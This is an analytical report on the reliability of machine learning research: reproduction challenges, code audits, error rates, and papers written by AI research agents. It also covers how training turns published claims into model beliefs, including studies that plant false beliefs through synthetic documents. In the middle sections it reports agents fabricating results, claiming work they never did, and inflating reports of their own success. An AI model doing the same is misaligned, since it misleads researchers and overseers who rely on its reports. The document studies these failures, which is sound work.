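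Some falsifications concerned arithmetic. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations marked all six claims from a paper on relational reasoning as false after recalculating the figures from the paper's own tables, without running a model. One claim was that performance dropped by 45%, but the drop in the tables was 35%. The mistake is worth correcting, but a 35% drop is still large. If the judge agreed, this logbook earned as many points as six full reproductions.

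The scoring also gave participants a reason not to report a test as inconclusive, since that earned nothing. Salunkhe and colleagues say the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification, and Abid reports some turned out to be wrong. ProCreations alone claimed 267 falsifications, and another participant's logbook had verified the same claim in 142 of those cases. The 23% figure therefore depends heavily on how thorough the rechecking was.

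Other falsifications were well founded. Abid describes a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code optimized a different quantity from the one in its theory, and another paper whose evaluation was distorted by padding tokens (filler that makes texts the same length). Authors confirmed several of the problems and began correcting their papers. Their confirmations are better evidence than the judge's verdicts, because they knew the work and had reason to defend it.

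### Missing files and expensive experiments

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, checked the 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for oral presentation. These were about 0.7% of submissions, so they should have been among the best. SAI's software downloads each paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments, and compares the output with each claim. SAI sells reviews of research, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary peer review misses problems.

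Two Chinese press accounts say that SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight, but they give different totals. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the technology outlet Synced (机器之心), counts these papers out of 105 completed reproductions. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), from the outlet QbitAI, counts them out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims.

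If the 92 papers are among the 105, then for both accounts to be right, none of the other 13 can have passed the 40% mark. That is unlikely, because the median score was about the same whether SAI required one, three or five checkable claims. One outlet has probably used the wrong total, but the share is similar either way, since 34 is 32% of 105 and 37% of 92.

The failure rate reported from this audit depends heavily on the threshold. 程 describes 58 of 92 papers (63%) as impossible to reproduce, counting every paper that did not pass 40%. 机器之心 emphasizes the 80% threshold, which 97 of 105 papers (92%) did not meet.

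Scores were low partly because SAI couldn't complete many of the experiments. SAI reproduced 28–30% of the claims in the median paper. When it left out experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had, the median rose to 42–50%. SAI estimated that fully rerunning a typical oral paper would cost about $8,900 at Google's cloud prices. For 17 papers the estimate was above $100,000, and for the most expensive it was nearly $2.2 million. A low score for one of those papers may be due more to the cost of computing than to a problem with the claim.

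The authors were responsible for other failures. Some code didn't run or lacked files, and four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat their experiments exactly. SAI also found discrepancies that a reader of the paper would have missed. One paper promoted its method as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Another paper included a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the scores.

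Salunkhe and colleagues examined how much reproducing a result depends on what authors release. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and, for each, set one result for agents to reproduce, a margin of error and a computing limit. They took each result from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. For a paper on adapting models that connect images and text, for example, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

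They tested four agents once on each paper. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts from logs and output files, and recomputed scores when the records were unclear. It gave no credit for a number copied from the paper. Human graders who didn't know its scores agreed with it fairly well about which attempts had succeeded (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect). These were the best results by any agent:

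| What the authors released | Share of 687 NeurIPS papers | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data but no weights | 44% | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code | 13% | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The remaining 10% of papers had no experiments to reproduce or depended on files that outsiders couldn't get. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 27 of the 100 papers. Its success rate is about 30% when the three kinds of release are weighted by how common they are. The real figure for the conference would probably be lower, because the 100 papers exclude the most expensive experiments and those that need a paid model.

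Stronger agents would do better. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and the agents they tested stopped early, using on average only 29% of their computing budget in failed attempts. The 41% is therefore best read as what a fairly cheap agent could do in one attempt.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

The four agents attempted the same papers, so the papers can't explain the differences in their results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27, and the weakest agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reproduced 10. At least 17 of MiniMax's 90 failures were therefore on papers that DeepSeek reproduced.

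Salunkhe and colleagues also had a language model classify what went wrong. In 76 of the 299 failures it labelled, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the permitted margin. In most of the others, the agent didn't run the experiment faithfully. Agents wrote their own version of a method without checking any part of it against the paper (63 attempts), ran the wrong experiment (46), or couldn't get the software working. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same computers, so even the 76 misses from faithful runs could come from an agent's mistake, random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper.

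The agents' own conclusions were unreliable too. MiniMax reported 43 successful reproductions, more than four times as many as the grader confirmed. DeepSeek reported only 19, but the grader found 27. A study that relied on the agents' reports would have ranked the weakest agent above the strongest.

A worked example shows how much a single attempt should change someone's mind. The inputs are illustrative, not measured. Suppose 40% of claims are true, and an attempt succeeds on 40% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of 100 claims, 40 are true and 60 are false:

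| | True claims | False claims | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | 16 | 3 | 19 | 84% |
| Attempt fails | 24 | 57 | 81 | 30% |

A success raises the probability that a claim is true from 40% to 84%, because true claims are eight times as likely as false ones to produce a success. A failure lowers it only to 30%, because most attempts fail even when the claim is true. Someone who treated every failure as a refutation would wrongly reject 24 of the 40 true claims and conclude from the 19 successes that only 19% of claims hold up.

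A failed attempt is more informative when the agent is more competent. If agents succeeded on 90% of true claims instead of 40%, a failure would lower the probability that the claim is true to about 7%. A second failure by the same weak agent is weaker evidence than one by a different team that took a different approach, because the agent may make the same mistake every time.

The 84% figure also assumes that attempts succeed on only 5% of false claims. This assumption often fails because many false claims, like the one about the invented optimizer, are easy to reproduce with the authors' own scripts. If attempts succeeded on 30% of false claims, a success would raise the probability to just 47%.

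### Checking papers against their code and equations

Looking for errors without repeating the main experiments takes fewer resources. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent called AuditOwl to compare papers' claims with their code. They randomly sampled 100 papers with experiments from the conference's main track and found code for 87. After a second pass tried to refute the discrepancies the agent had found, 609 remained, with a median of seven per paper. The system rated 388 of them as medium or high severity.

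Most of these findings appear to be real. Eleven machine learning researchers examined 120 of them, from 30 papers, and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. About half of the findings came with a small program that a person could run to confirm them. The researchers judged only problems that AuditOwl had reported, so their ratings don't show how many it missed.

A discrepancy does not show that a result is false. Most of the problems were incomplete code or differences between the paper's method and the code's. AuditOwl could find the code behind every traced result in only 8% of papers. A mismatch is more serious than missing code, because the number in the table may come from a different method than the one in the text. An engineer who followed the text might then fail to reproduce a result that the authors did obtain. Iversen and colleagues also found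 technical bugs and serious flaws in method, which could overturn a result, but someone would have to fix the code and rerun it to find out.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built from GPT-5 to look for errors in papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong equation or a faulty step in a proof. The paper reports that it found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. At NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

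About 83% of the errors the checker flagged were real, which would reduce the estimate from 4.7 to 3.9 errors per paper. The checker also missed about 40% of real errors, and allowing for those raises the estimate to about 6.5. This assumes that both rates apply equally to all the papers and all kinds of error, which they may not. The checker could still be useful for repairs, as it proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

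Most of these errors probably don't affect whether a method works. Just over half involved mathematics or formulas, and a misprinted equation doesn't affect an experiment if the code used the right one. Errors that could change how a reader interprets the results are more relevant. At least one appeared in 30.8% of NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of ICLR papers, though this category is broad.

The rise in errors per paper at NeurIPS is harder to interpret. Authors may have become more careless as the field grew and they hurried to publish. But papers may also have become longer, particularly in their appendices, which would give the checker more text to find errors in. The error count can't separate these explanations. The trend is a reason to worry about quality, but it doesn't show that the share of results that hold up has fallen by a similar amount.

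### What survival rates are possible

Estimates for the same conference can differ widely. The judge in the ICML challenge marked as verified 91% of the claims tested by the leaderboard's top participant and 83% of those tested by ProCreations, while the median in SAI's audit of ICML oral papers was 28–30%. Challenge participants could choose papers that suited their agents and budgets, whereas SAI took on every oral paper, however expensive. The two approaches could give different results even if both were carried out competently.

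Turning a success rate into a survival rate requires two more numbers. Let *s* be the survival rate, *t* the chance that an attempt succeeds on a true claim, and *f* the chance that it succeeds on a false one. The share of attempts that succeed is then *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*. If that share is *r*, the survival rate is (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). DeepSeek reproduced 27 of 100 papers, so *r* is 0.27, but nobody has measured *t* or *f*. The survival rate changes enormously with the guess:

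| Assumed success rate on true claims (*t*) | Survival rate if 5% of false claims succeed | Survival rate if 20% of false claims succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 70% |
| 40% | 63% | 35% |
| 60% | 40% | 18% |
| 90% | 26% | 10% |

The bottom row is the least plausible. So many of the agents' failures came from their own mistakes that it would be surprising if any of them could reproduce 90% of true claims. The RECLAIM results are therefore weaker evidence of very low survival rates than they might seem from the 27%.

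The right-hand column may still overstate how well the papers hold up. The target in RECLAIM was usually a method's own score, such as the 79.42% accuracy, and an agent can match it whether or not the baseline was fair. For a claim that is false only because of a weak baseline, *f* may be as high as *t*. If this held for all false claims, the success rate would contain no information about the survival rate. Tests with stronger baselines come closer to measuring what an engineer choosing a method needs to know, but they cover few papers.

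These studies are therefore compatible with survival rates from roughly 10% to nearly 90%. The rate can't be 0%, because agents have rebuilt some methods from the papers alone, or 100%, because authors have admitted to some false claims. Any single figure in that range would rest on guesses about *t* and *f*, so it shouldn't be presented as a measurement.

More attempts of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, because the headline figures combine new optimizers with theorems, datasets and applications, and there is no reason to expect all of these to hold up at the same rate. A useful estimate for optimizers would need a random sample of claims about optimizers, fair baselines, and people or agents skilled enough that a failure counts as evidence against the claim. It would also need a rule for partial success. If a paper claims a twofold speedup and a fair test finds 10%, the method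 is faster but the published claim is false, so whether the result holds up depends on whether the researchers set out to test for any speedup or for the published one.

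## Papers written with or by language models

Any survival rate describes papers from a particular period, and language models are changing how researchers produce papers. A model can edit a paper about research that people carried out, do part of the research, or produce the whole paper. These uses affect reliability differently, as the example of the imaginary optimizer shows.

If its inventors ran the experiments themselves and asked a model to polish their English, the two-point gain would be just as misleading. The model might strengthen or soften the claims in the abstract, but it would not change the evidence.

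If a method's inventors had a language model write the training code or choose the baselines, the model could affect the results themselves. It might introduce a bug that nobody notices, or run the thirty-nine baseline settings that they would have skipped. Its help could make a paper better or worse, depending on the model and how carefully people check its work.

The whole paper could also come from a research agent, a language model that proposes, runs and writes up experiments using tools. In that case, perhaps no person has looked at the logs, and the paper may describe an experiment that never took place. Most of the measurements are of such papers, because agents leave behind code and logs that others can compare with the text.

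### The surge in submissions

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's own blog. September submissions grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, and by about 40% a year between 2024 and 2026. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, nearly 16,000 fewer than it did.

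Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools, but that part is not a count of machine-written papers. Some of it probably comes from people finishing sound studies faster, and models also helped with papers that people would have written anyway. The figures cover all arXiv subjects, not just machine learning.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap. According to a summary by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the limit by having different members submit.

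Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. But the cap affects only people who would submit three or more papers a month, so it can't slow growth much if the growth comes from many people submitting one or two.

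arXiv also requires computer scientists to get review articles and position papers accepted by a journal or conference before posting them. The Decoder links this rule to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. A generated review needs no new experiments, and it can repeat the imaginary optimizer's two-point gain as an established fact. Authors who leave unchecked model output in a paper also risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The evidence must be incontrovertible, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, and it is much harder to prove that an accuracy figure was invented.

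### What detectors can tell

One way to estimate how many papers contain machine-written text is to compare word frequencies before and after chatbots became common. Suppose a word appears in 2% of abstracts that people write unaided and in 10% of those that a model writes or edits. If the word now appears in 4% of all abstracts, the share *a* that involved a model satisfies 0.02(1 − *a*) + 0.10*a* = 0.04, so *a* is 25%.

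The 10% figure is the weak point because it changes whenever companies release new models or authors learn to delete telltale words. If the true figure were 6%, the same data would imply that models helped write 50% of abstracts.

Judging whether a single paper is machine-written is harder. Many detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Suppose a detector flags 80% of machine-written papers and 5% of the rest, and one paper in ten is machine-written. Out of 1,000 papers, it will flag 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, so more than a third of the papers it flags will not be machine-written.

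Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor way to find bad research, because it would flag an honest study whose English was polished by a language model along with an agent's paper full of invented results. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a method that checks the results, using a language model to find tables whose numbers fit poorly with their textual structure. The method is meant for choosing which papers a person should examine, and the paper cautions against using its output to estimate how common fabrication is.

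### Checking agents' papers against their code

Human reviewers can miss invented results even when they know a machine wrote the paper. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six research systems specifications based on eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which eight were too short to review. An automated review accepted 10 of the other 37. Human experts then reviewed those 10 and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

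That percentage is a share of reviews, not papers, and covers only papers that had passed the automated review. Most of the systems used GPT-4o or similarly old models, so the percentage is a poor guide to what agents do now.

One of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, so any new experimental results in them can't be real. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest share for any system they assessed. This suggests that invented results can look plausible to an expert who sees only the text, although the comparison involves very few papers, and some of them may have needed no experiments.

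Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, checked the code as well. They used a coding agent to extract 6,978 claims, mostly numerical results, from 144 AI-generated papers. The agent looked for contradictions between each paper and its code, and ran the experiments when reading the code wasn't enough. The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, where people could also contribute:

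| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims the agent couldn't check | Claims judged fabricated | Papers with at least one such claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
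| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The agent judged 21.2% of all claims to be fabricated, but the rate varied widely between papers. Half of the fabricated claims came from the 27 rejected conference papers. The accepted papers look much better partly because the agent couldn't check most of their claims. Of the claims it could check, it judged 37% to be fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones.

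Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for any mismatch between a paper and its data, code or results, including honest bugs. A language model classified about 40% of the flagged claims, or roughly 8% of all claims, as involving made-up data or hard-coded or simulated values. The 85.5% success rate reported in one conference paper came from an evaluation script that started from a fixed value of 0.85 and added random noise.

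Six AI researchers checked the 144 fabrications that the agent had reported in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142. They didn't look for fabrications it had missed, but there were probably many. A second coding agent reported 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the researchers confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in similar ways, the first one missed at least 128. Chen and colleagues chose the first agent for the full study because it made fewer false reports, so the rates they reported are probably too low.

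FARS, the newest system, had by far the lowest rate in the table. Its own evaluation, *FARS* (2026), is less favorable, with human reviewers flagging integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (28%). The two audits used different methods, and a sample of 30 papers is small enough that chance could explain part of the gap.

### Tests of newer agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine agents that were at the frontier in August 2026. Scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and scientific machine learning. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of conditions the follow-up had to meet. The agents had no time limit, and the team restarted them up to five times if their work was unfinished.

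None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 (84%) failed the integrity check. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, on which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of tasks in 2025. The two percentages come from different tests, so their similarity doesn't show that agents have stopped improving. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. Claude Opus 5 met 60% of the individual integrity requirements, and its successor, Opus 5.5, met 90%.

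A paper had to meet every integrity requirement to pass, about 18 on average. An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each one independently would meet all 18 only 58% of the time. This strictness explains little of the failure rate, though, because 104 papers would still fail if they needed to meet only 90% of the requirements.

The choice of judge mattered more. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which scored best. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, but it also ranked OpenAI's agents highest. If the two judges disagreed at the same rate on the other papers, the number of failures would fall from 114 to about 84, still 62% of the total.

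The most common problem, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't. Faults familiar from human research were less common, with agents using held-out data during development in 23 submissions and misreporting baseline results in 15. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) had already identified data leakage and inappropriate choice of benchmarks as potential problems with automated research.

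Some false claims seem to come from careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but based the program on the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of the agents' work records by hand and found overly lenient checking of this general kind in 58.

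### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent can report a false result without inventing a number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in *Into the Unknown* with the agents' files. Of the 211 that were experimental results, 53 lacked support. For 47 of these, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. They found no source for the other six, some of which an agent may have calculated and never saved.

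In one paper, an agent reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. Other agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average of several. These errors can do as much damage as fabrication, because a reader who sees the baseline's score attributed to the new method may draw the wrong conclusion about which one works.

Unsupported numbers are also hard to catch automatically. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept about nine in ten of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It then tries slightly altered numbers in its place and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them.

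Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 were correct according to the human labels. But most of the numbers it didn't certify were also correct, so a failure to certify is not evidence of an error. The checker also needs the agent's result files, which a corpus builder who has only the finished paper can't supply.

The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers on average, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, even though Opus 5.5 had done well with the original judge. That judge checked only a few numbers in each paper, so an agent may report its main results correctly while many of its other numbers remain hard to trace.

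### Comparison with human research

Both Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues checked only papers by AI systems. Their studies give good reason to distrust those papers, but they don't show how much less reliable the papers are than papers by people. People also misdescribe their own experiments. The audit by Iversen and colleagues found a median of seven discrepancies per paper at NeurIPS 2025, so many papers by people might fail an integrity check as strict as the one in *Into the Unknown*.

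*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* makes a more direct comparison by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and having the original authors grade the results. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, the agents did competent engineering but made little scientific progress, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers is a very small sample, but the graders knew what a good answer required.

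There is less evidence about papers that people write with a model's help. The Agents4Science results show that human involvement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since 38 of the 54 papers contained at least one mismatch that Chen and colleagues counted as fabrication. But because an AI was the main author of those papers, the results are weak evidence about researchers who run their own experiments and use a model to debug the code, and no evidence about those who use one only to correct their grammar.

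### How many reach a training corpus

The open corpora that document their contents mostly predate the surge in papers written with language models. The arXiv set in Olmo 3 ends in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and its collection of PDFs ends in December 2024. Companies that assemble a corpus now will pick up many more of these papers.

By a rough calculation, arXiv received about 160,000 more papers between September 2024 and September 2026 than the earlier trend would have produced. This assumes that submissions grew smoothly over that period. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page lists 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026, so the excess is about 5% of the archive. At October's pace, another 500,000 would arrive within a year, a sixth of everything submitted in arXiv's first 34 years. These figures don't measure how many of the papers came from agents.

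Agents' papers can also reach a corpus without being on arXiv. Lee and colleagues put their agents' papers on a public website. A crawler could collect all of them, including the 114 that failed the integrity check. The site labels the papers as AI-written, but a pipeline that keeps only the text of each paper could lose that label.

None of the corpus filters described earlier removes papers because a model wrote them. ByteDance's grader, which scores papers for rigour and support, might reject some of the worst, but it judges only the text. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers that relied mainly on the text raised concerns about only 14% of the fabrications that Chen and colleagues detected. A similar grader would probably let most papers with fabrications through, and later models would then learn from earlier models' mistakes. The effect could be greatest for obscure methods, where a single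 agent-written paper might be half of what a model reads about the method.

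## How training turns published claims into a model's beliefs

A language model learns from papers by predicting the next token, whether people or agents wrote them. Suppose 100 abstracts each introduce a new optimizer, and 90 report a gain over the baseline, but only 40 of those gains would hold up in a fair test. Suppose also that the other ten optimizers really don't help, so 40 of the 100 work. Ten abstracts reporting no gain is probably a high estimate, since McGreivy and Hakim found no abstracts with only negative results in their sample.

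Suppose also that the abstracts look alike up to the point where the result appears. The model then has to give a single probability, *p*, that the next words report a gain. Its average penalty is

−0.9 ln *p* − 0.1 ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is −0.9/*p* + 0.1/(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.9, where the penalty is 0.33. If the model's estimate were 0.4, the share of the optimizers that work, the penalty would be 0.88, and training would push the estimate up to 0.9.

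Like the Brier score, this penalty is a proper scoring rule, but the honest probability it rewards is only about the wording of an abstract. A probability of 0.9 is correct for the text, but the model is wrong if it gives the same answer when an engineer asks whether one of these optimizers works. More abstracts of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because they would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

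### What could correct the estimate

A real corpus contains more than inventors' abstracts. Suppose it also includes 20 re-evaluations in which independent researchers tune the baselines properly, and eight of them find a gain. A model that treated all 120 documents alike would put the probability of a reported gain at 98/120, or 0.82, for a total penalty of 57.2. A model that distinguished the two kinds of document would put it at 0.9 for the inventors' abstracts and 0.4 for the re-evaluations, for a total penalty of 46.0. Training therefore rewards a model for learning that independent tests find gains less often. The model needs this information to answer the engineer, and it has to draw on the re-evaluations when it answers.

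A model could also use cues in the text, such as the size of the claimed gain, to judge whether a claim is true. But training teaches it to do so only if the cue helps it predict some other text, such as the results table of a later paper that tests the same method. If nobody re-tests the methods, the model has no evidence from which to learn that modest claims are more likely to be true.

Agreement between documents may also help a model distinguish true claims from false ones. True claims tend to be consistent because they describe the same world, while mistakes can go in any direction. But overclaims mostly err in the same direction, so they can agree with each other too. Most of the speedup claims that Wen and colleagues listed were twofold, so a model that favoured agreement would favour the wrong number.

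### Predicting a claim and asserting it

A model can predict a claim without asserting it. A model trained on thousands of horoscopes can write a convincing new one and still say, when asked, that the planets don't determine people's careers. A model could likewise learn to complete an abstract about an optimizer by claiming a two-point gain, yet tell an engineer that most such gains disappear.

Post-training affects which of these a user gets, because it trains the model to answer as an assistant that tries to be accurate. This can bring out knowledge the model already has. Pretraining supplies plenty of sceptical text about horoscopes, but it may supply none about an optimizer that only its inventors have tested.

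Most researchers who study models' beliefs say that a model believes a claim if it answers questions and carries out tasks as though the claim were true. Some also look for signs of belief in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

### Learning which sources are reliable

A source's track record can change how much a model learns from its later claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, in effect "xyz is Cleopatra", and question-answer pairs gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags, which stood for two sources. Definitions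 with the first tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues next trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags were random strings, the difference must have come from the first stage of training. They call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model would learn later.

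The effect was small but clear across 20 repetitions. The second stage of training did not reward the model for favouring either tag. The model predicted both kinds of definition equally well, and the difference appeared only in its answers to questions. How well a model predicts papers is therefore a poor guide to which of their claims it will act on.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested less dependable tags. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the reliable source's few wrong definitions more than on the unreliable source's few right ones. If real training works the same way, a model could learn an occasional overclaim from a venue or research group with a good record more readily than a correction from an unknown group.

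The cause is uncertain. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. After the first stage, the push from a reliable definition was more closely aligned with the push from the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. Very large batches removed the effect, which would fit an explanation based on how training averages these pushes, but they also made the model worse at everything.

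The model may also store the definitions and learn to retrieve the reliable ones. If it checked the tag each time, its activations should contain some trace of which tag an alias came with. A simple classifier did not find this trace in the standard set-up. A model may therefore keep the effect of a source's reputation without being able to recall the source.

The finding suggests that labels could be useful in training. Metadata conditioning tries to use them by placing a note of each document's source or quality beside its text. But the evidence comes from toy data with an unusually clear signal, because every alias in the first stage came with questions whose answers exposed the unreliable source. Most overclaimed papers have no such answers in the corpus. Also, when asked directly for a person's name, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the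 reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained.

### Formal style and agreement with the majority

Random tags show what a model can learn, but pretrained models already have preferences. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured these preferences using conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. In one comparison, a person's newspaper-style biographies gave one birth date, university and employer, and the same number of novel-style biographies gave different ones. The study trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on all the biographies and recorded how often the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability.

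With no preference, the figure would be 50%. Here are the averages over five kinds of fact:

| Favoured style | Compared with | Share of facts for which the model favoured the first style |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports | Novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific reports | Social media | 59.1% |

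The model favoured newspapers and scientific reports equally. Its preferences between sources were modest and varied a lot with the type of fact. It favoured the newspaper version over the novel's in 80% of cases for birth dates but only 55% for employers. Pythia, a different model of similar size, favoured newspapers over social media 77% of the time, and the preference was stronger in larger versions.

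A model's preference for formal writing does little to help it judge papers about optimizers, because sound and unsound papers are both formal. The preference could even do harm if the only reports that a method failed are in forum threads or hastily written blog posts.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour a style when text in that style has tended to agree with the rest of the training data. They tested this *consistency hypothesis* by crediting conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, they also added biographies with no named source, which agreed with one group or the other in a chosen ratio. They added no such biographies for the other people.

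When the extra biographies were evenly split, the model showed almost no preference between the groups' claims about the second set of people. When they favoured the first group nine to one, the model learned to prefer that group in general, so it also favoured the group's claims about the second set, even though nothing else supported them. The same method worked when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. Balanced support also erased the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it.

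This is good evidence that agreement can create a preference, but weaker evidence that agreement created the original preferences during pretraining, which Li and colleagues didn't repeat. A source can also agree with the majority and still be wrong. In the example with 90 positive abstracts, a careful re-evaluation that finds no gain conflicts with most of the other documents. A model trained on that literature could learn to trust the re-evaluators less.

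### Repeating a false claim

The experiments so far trained models on conflicting claims. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, late 2025) tested what happens when thousands of documents all support the same false claim. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Another language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated this claim as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and used them to train Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that had already gone through post-training.

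They repeated this for 24 false claims, one at a time. The models applied the claims as well as reciting them. The model trained on the cake claim used the false temperature when writing software for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. For most claims, the models kept their position through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were less firmly held.

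Slocum and colleagues tested whether credible sources mattered by rewriting the documents to credit the claim to well-known people and institutions, to plausible fictional ones, or to nobody. The models believed all three versions about equally. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop.

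How well the documents reinforced the claim had a larger effect. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and improved them in several ways. Removing contradictions with the false story and stating the claim more directly both strengthened belief substantially, while making the documents look more realistic had much less effect. These effect sizes aren't strictly comparable with those from the experiment on sources, because this was a separate experiment that began with worse documents and so had more room for improvement.

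Warnings in the training documents did surprisingly little to prevent false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false details. Both versions reduced belief in the most outlandish claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. When asked about such a document, the models easily recognised that it was false. Either they didn't use this ability during training, or they used it and learned the claim anyway.

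One intervention did work. Models trained on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true didn't believe it once the instruction was removed. A model can therefore learn to produce a false claim without believing it, but a warning label alone doesn't teach it to do so.

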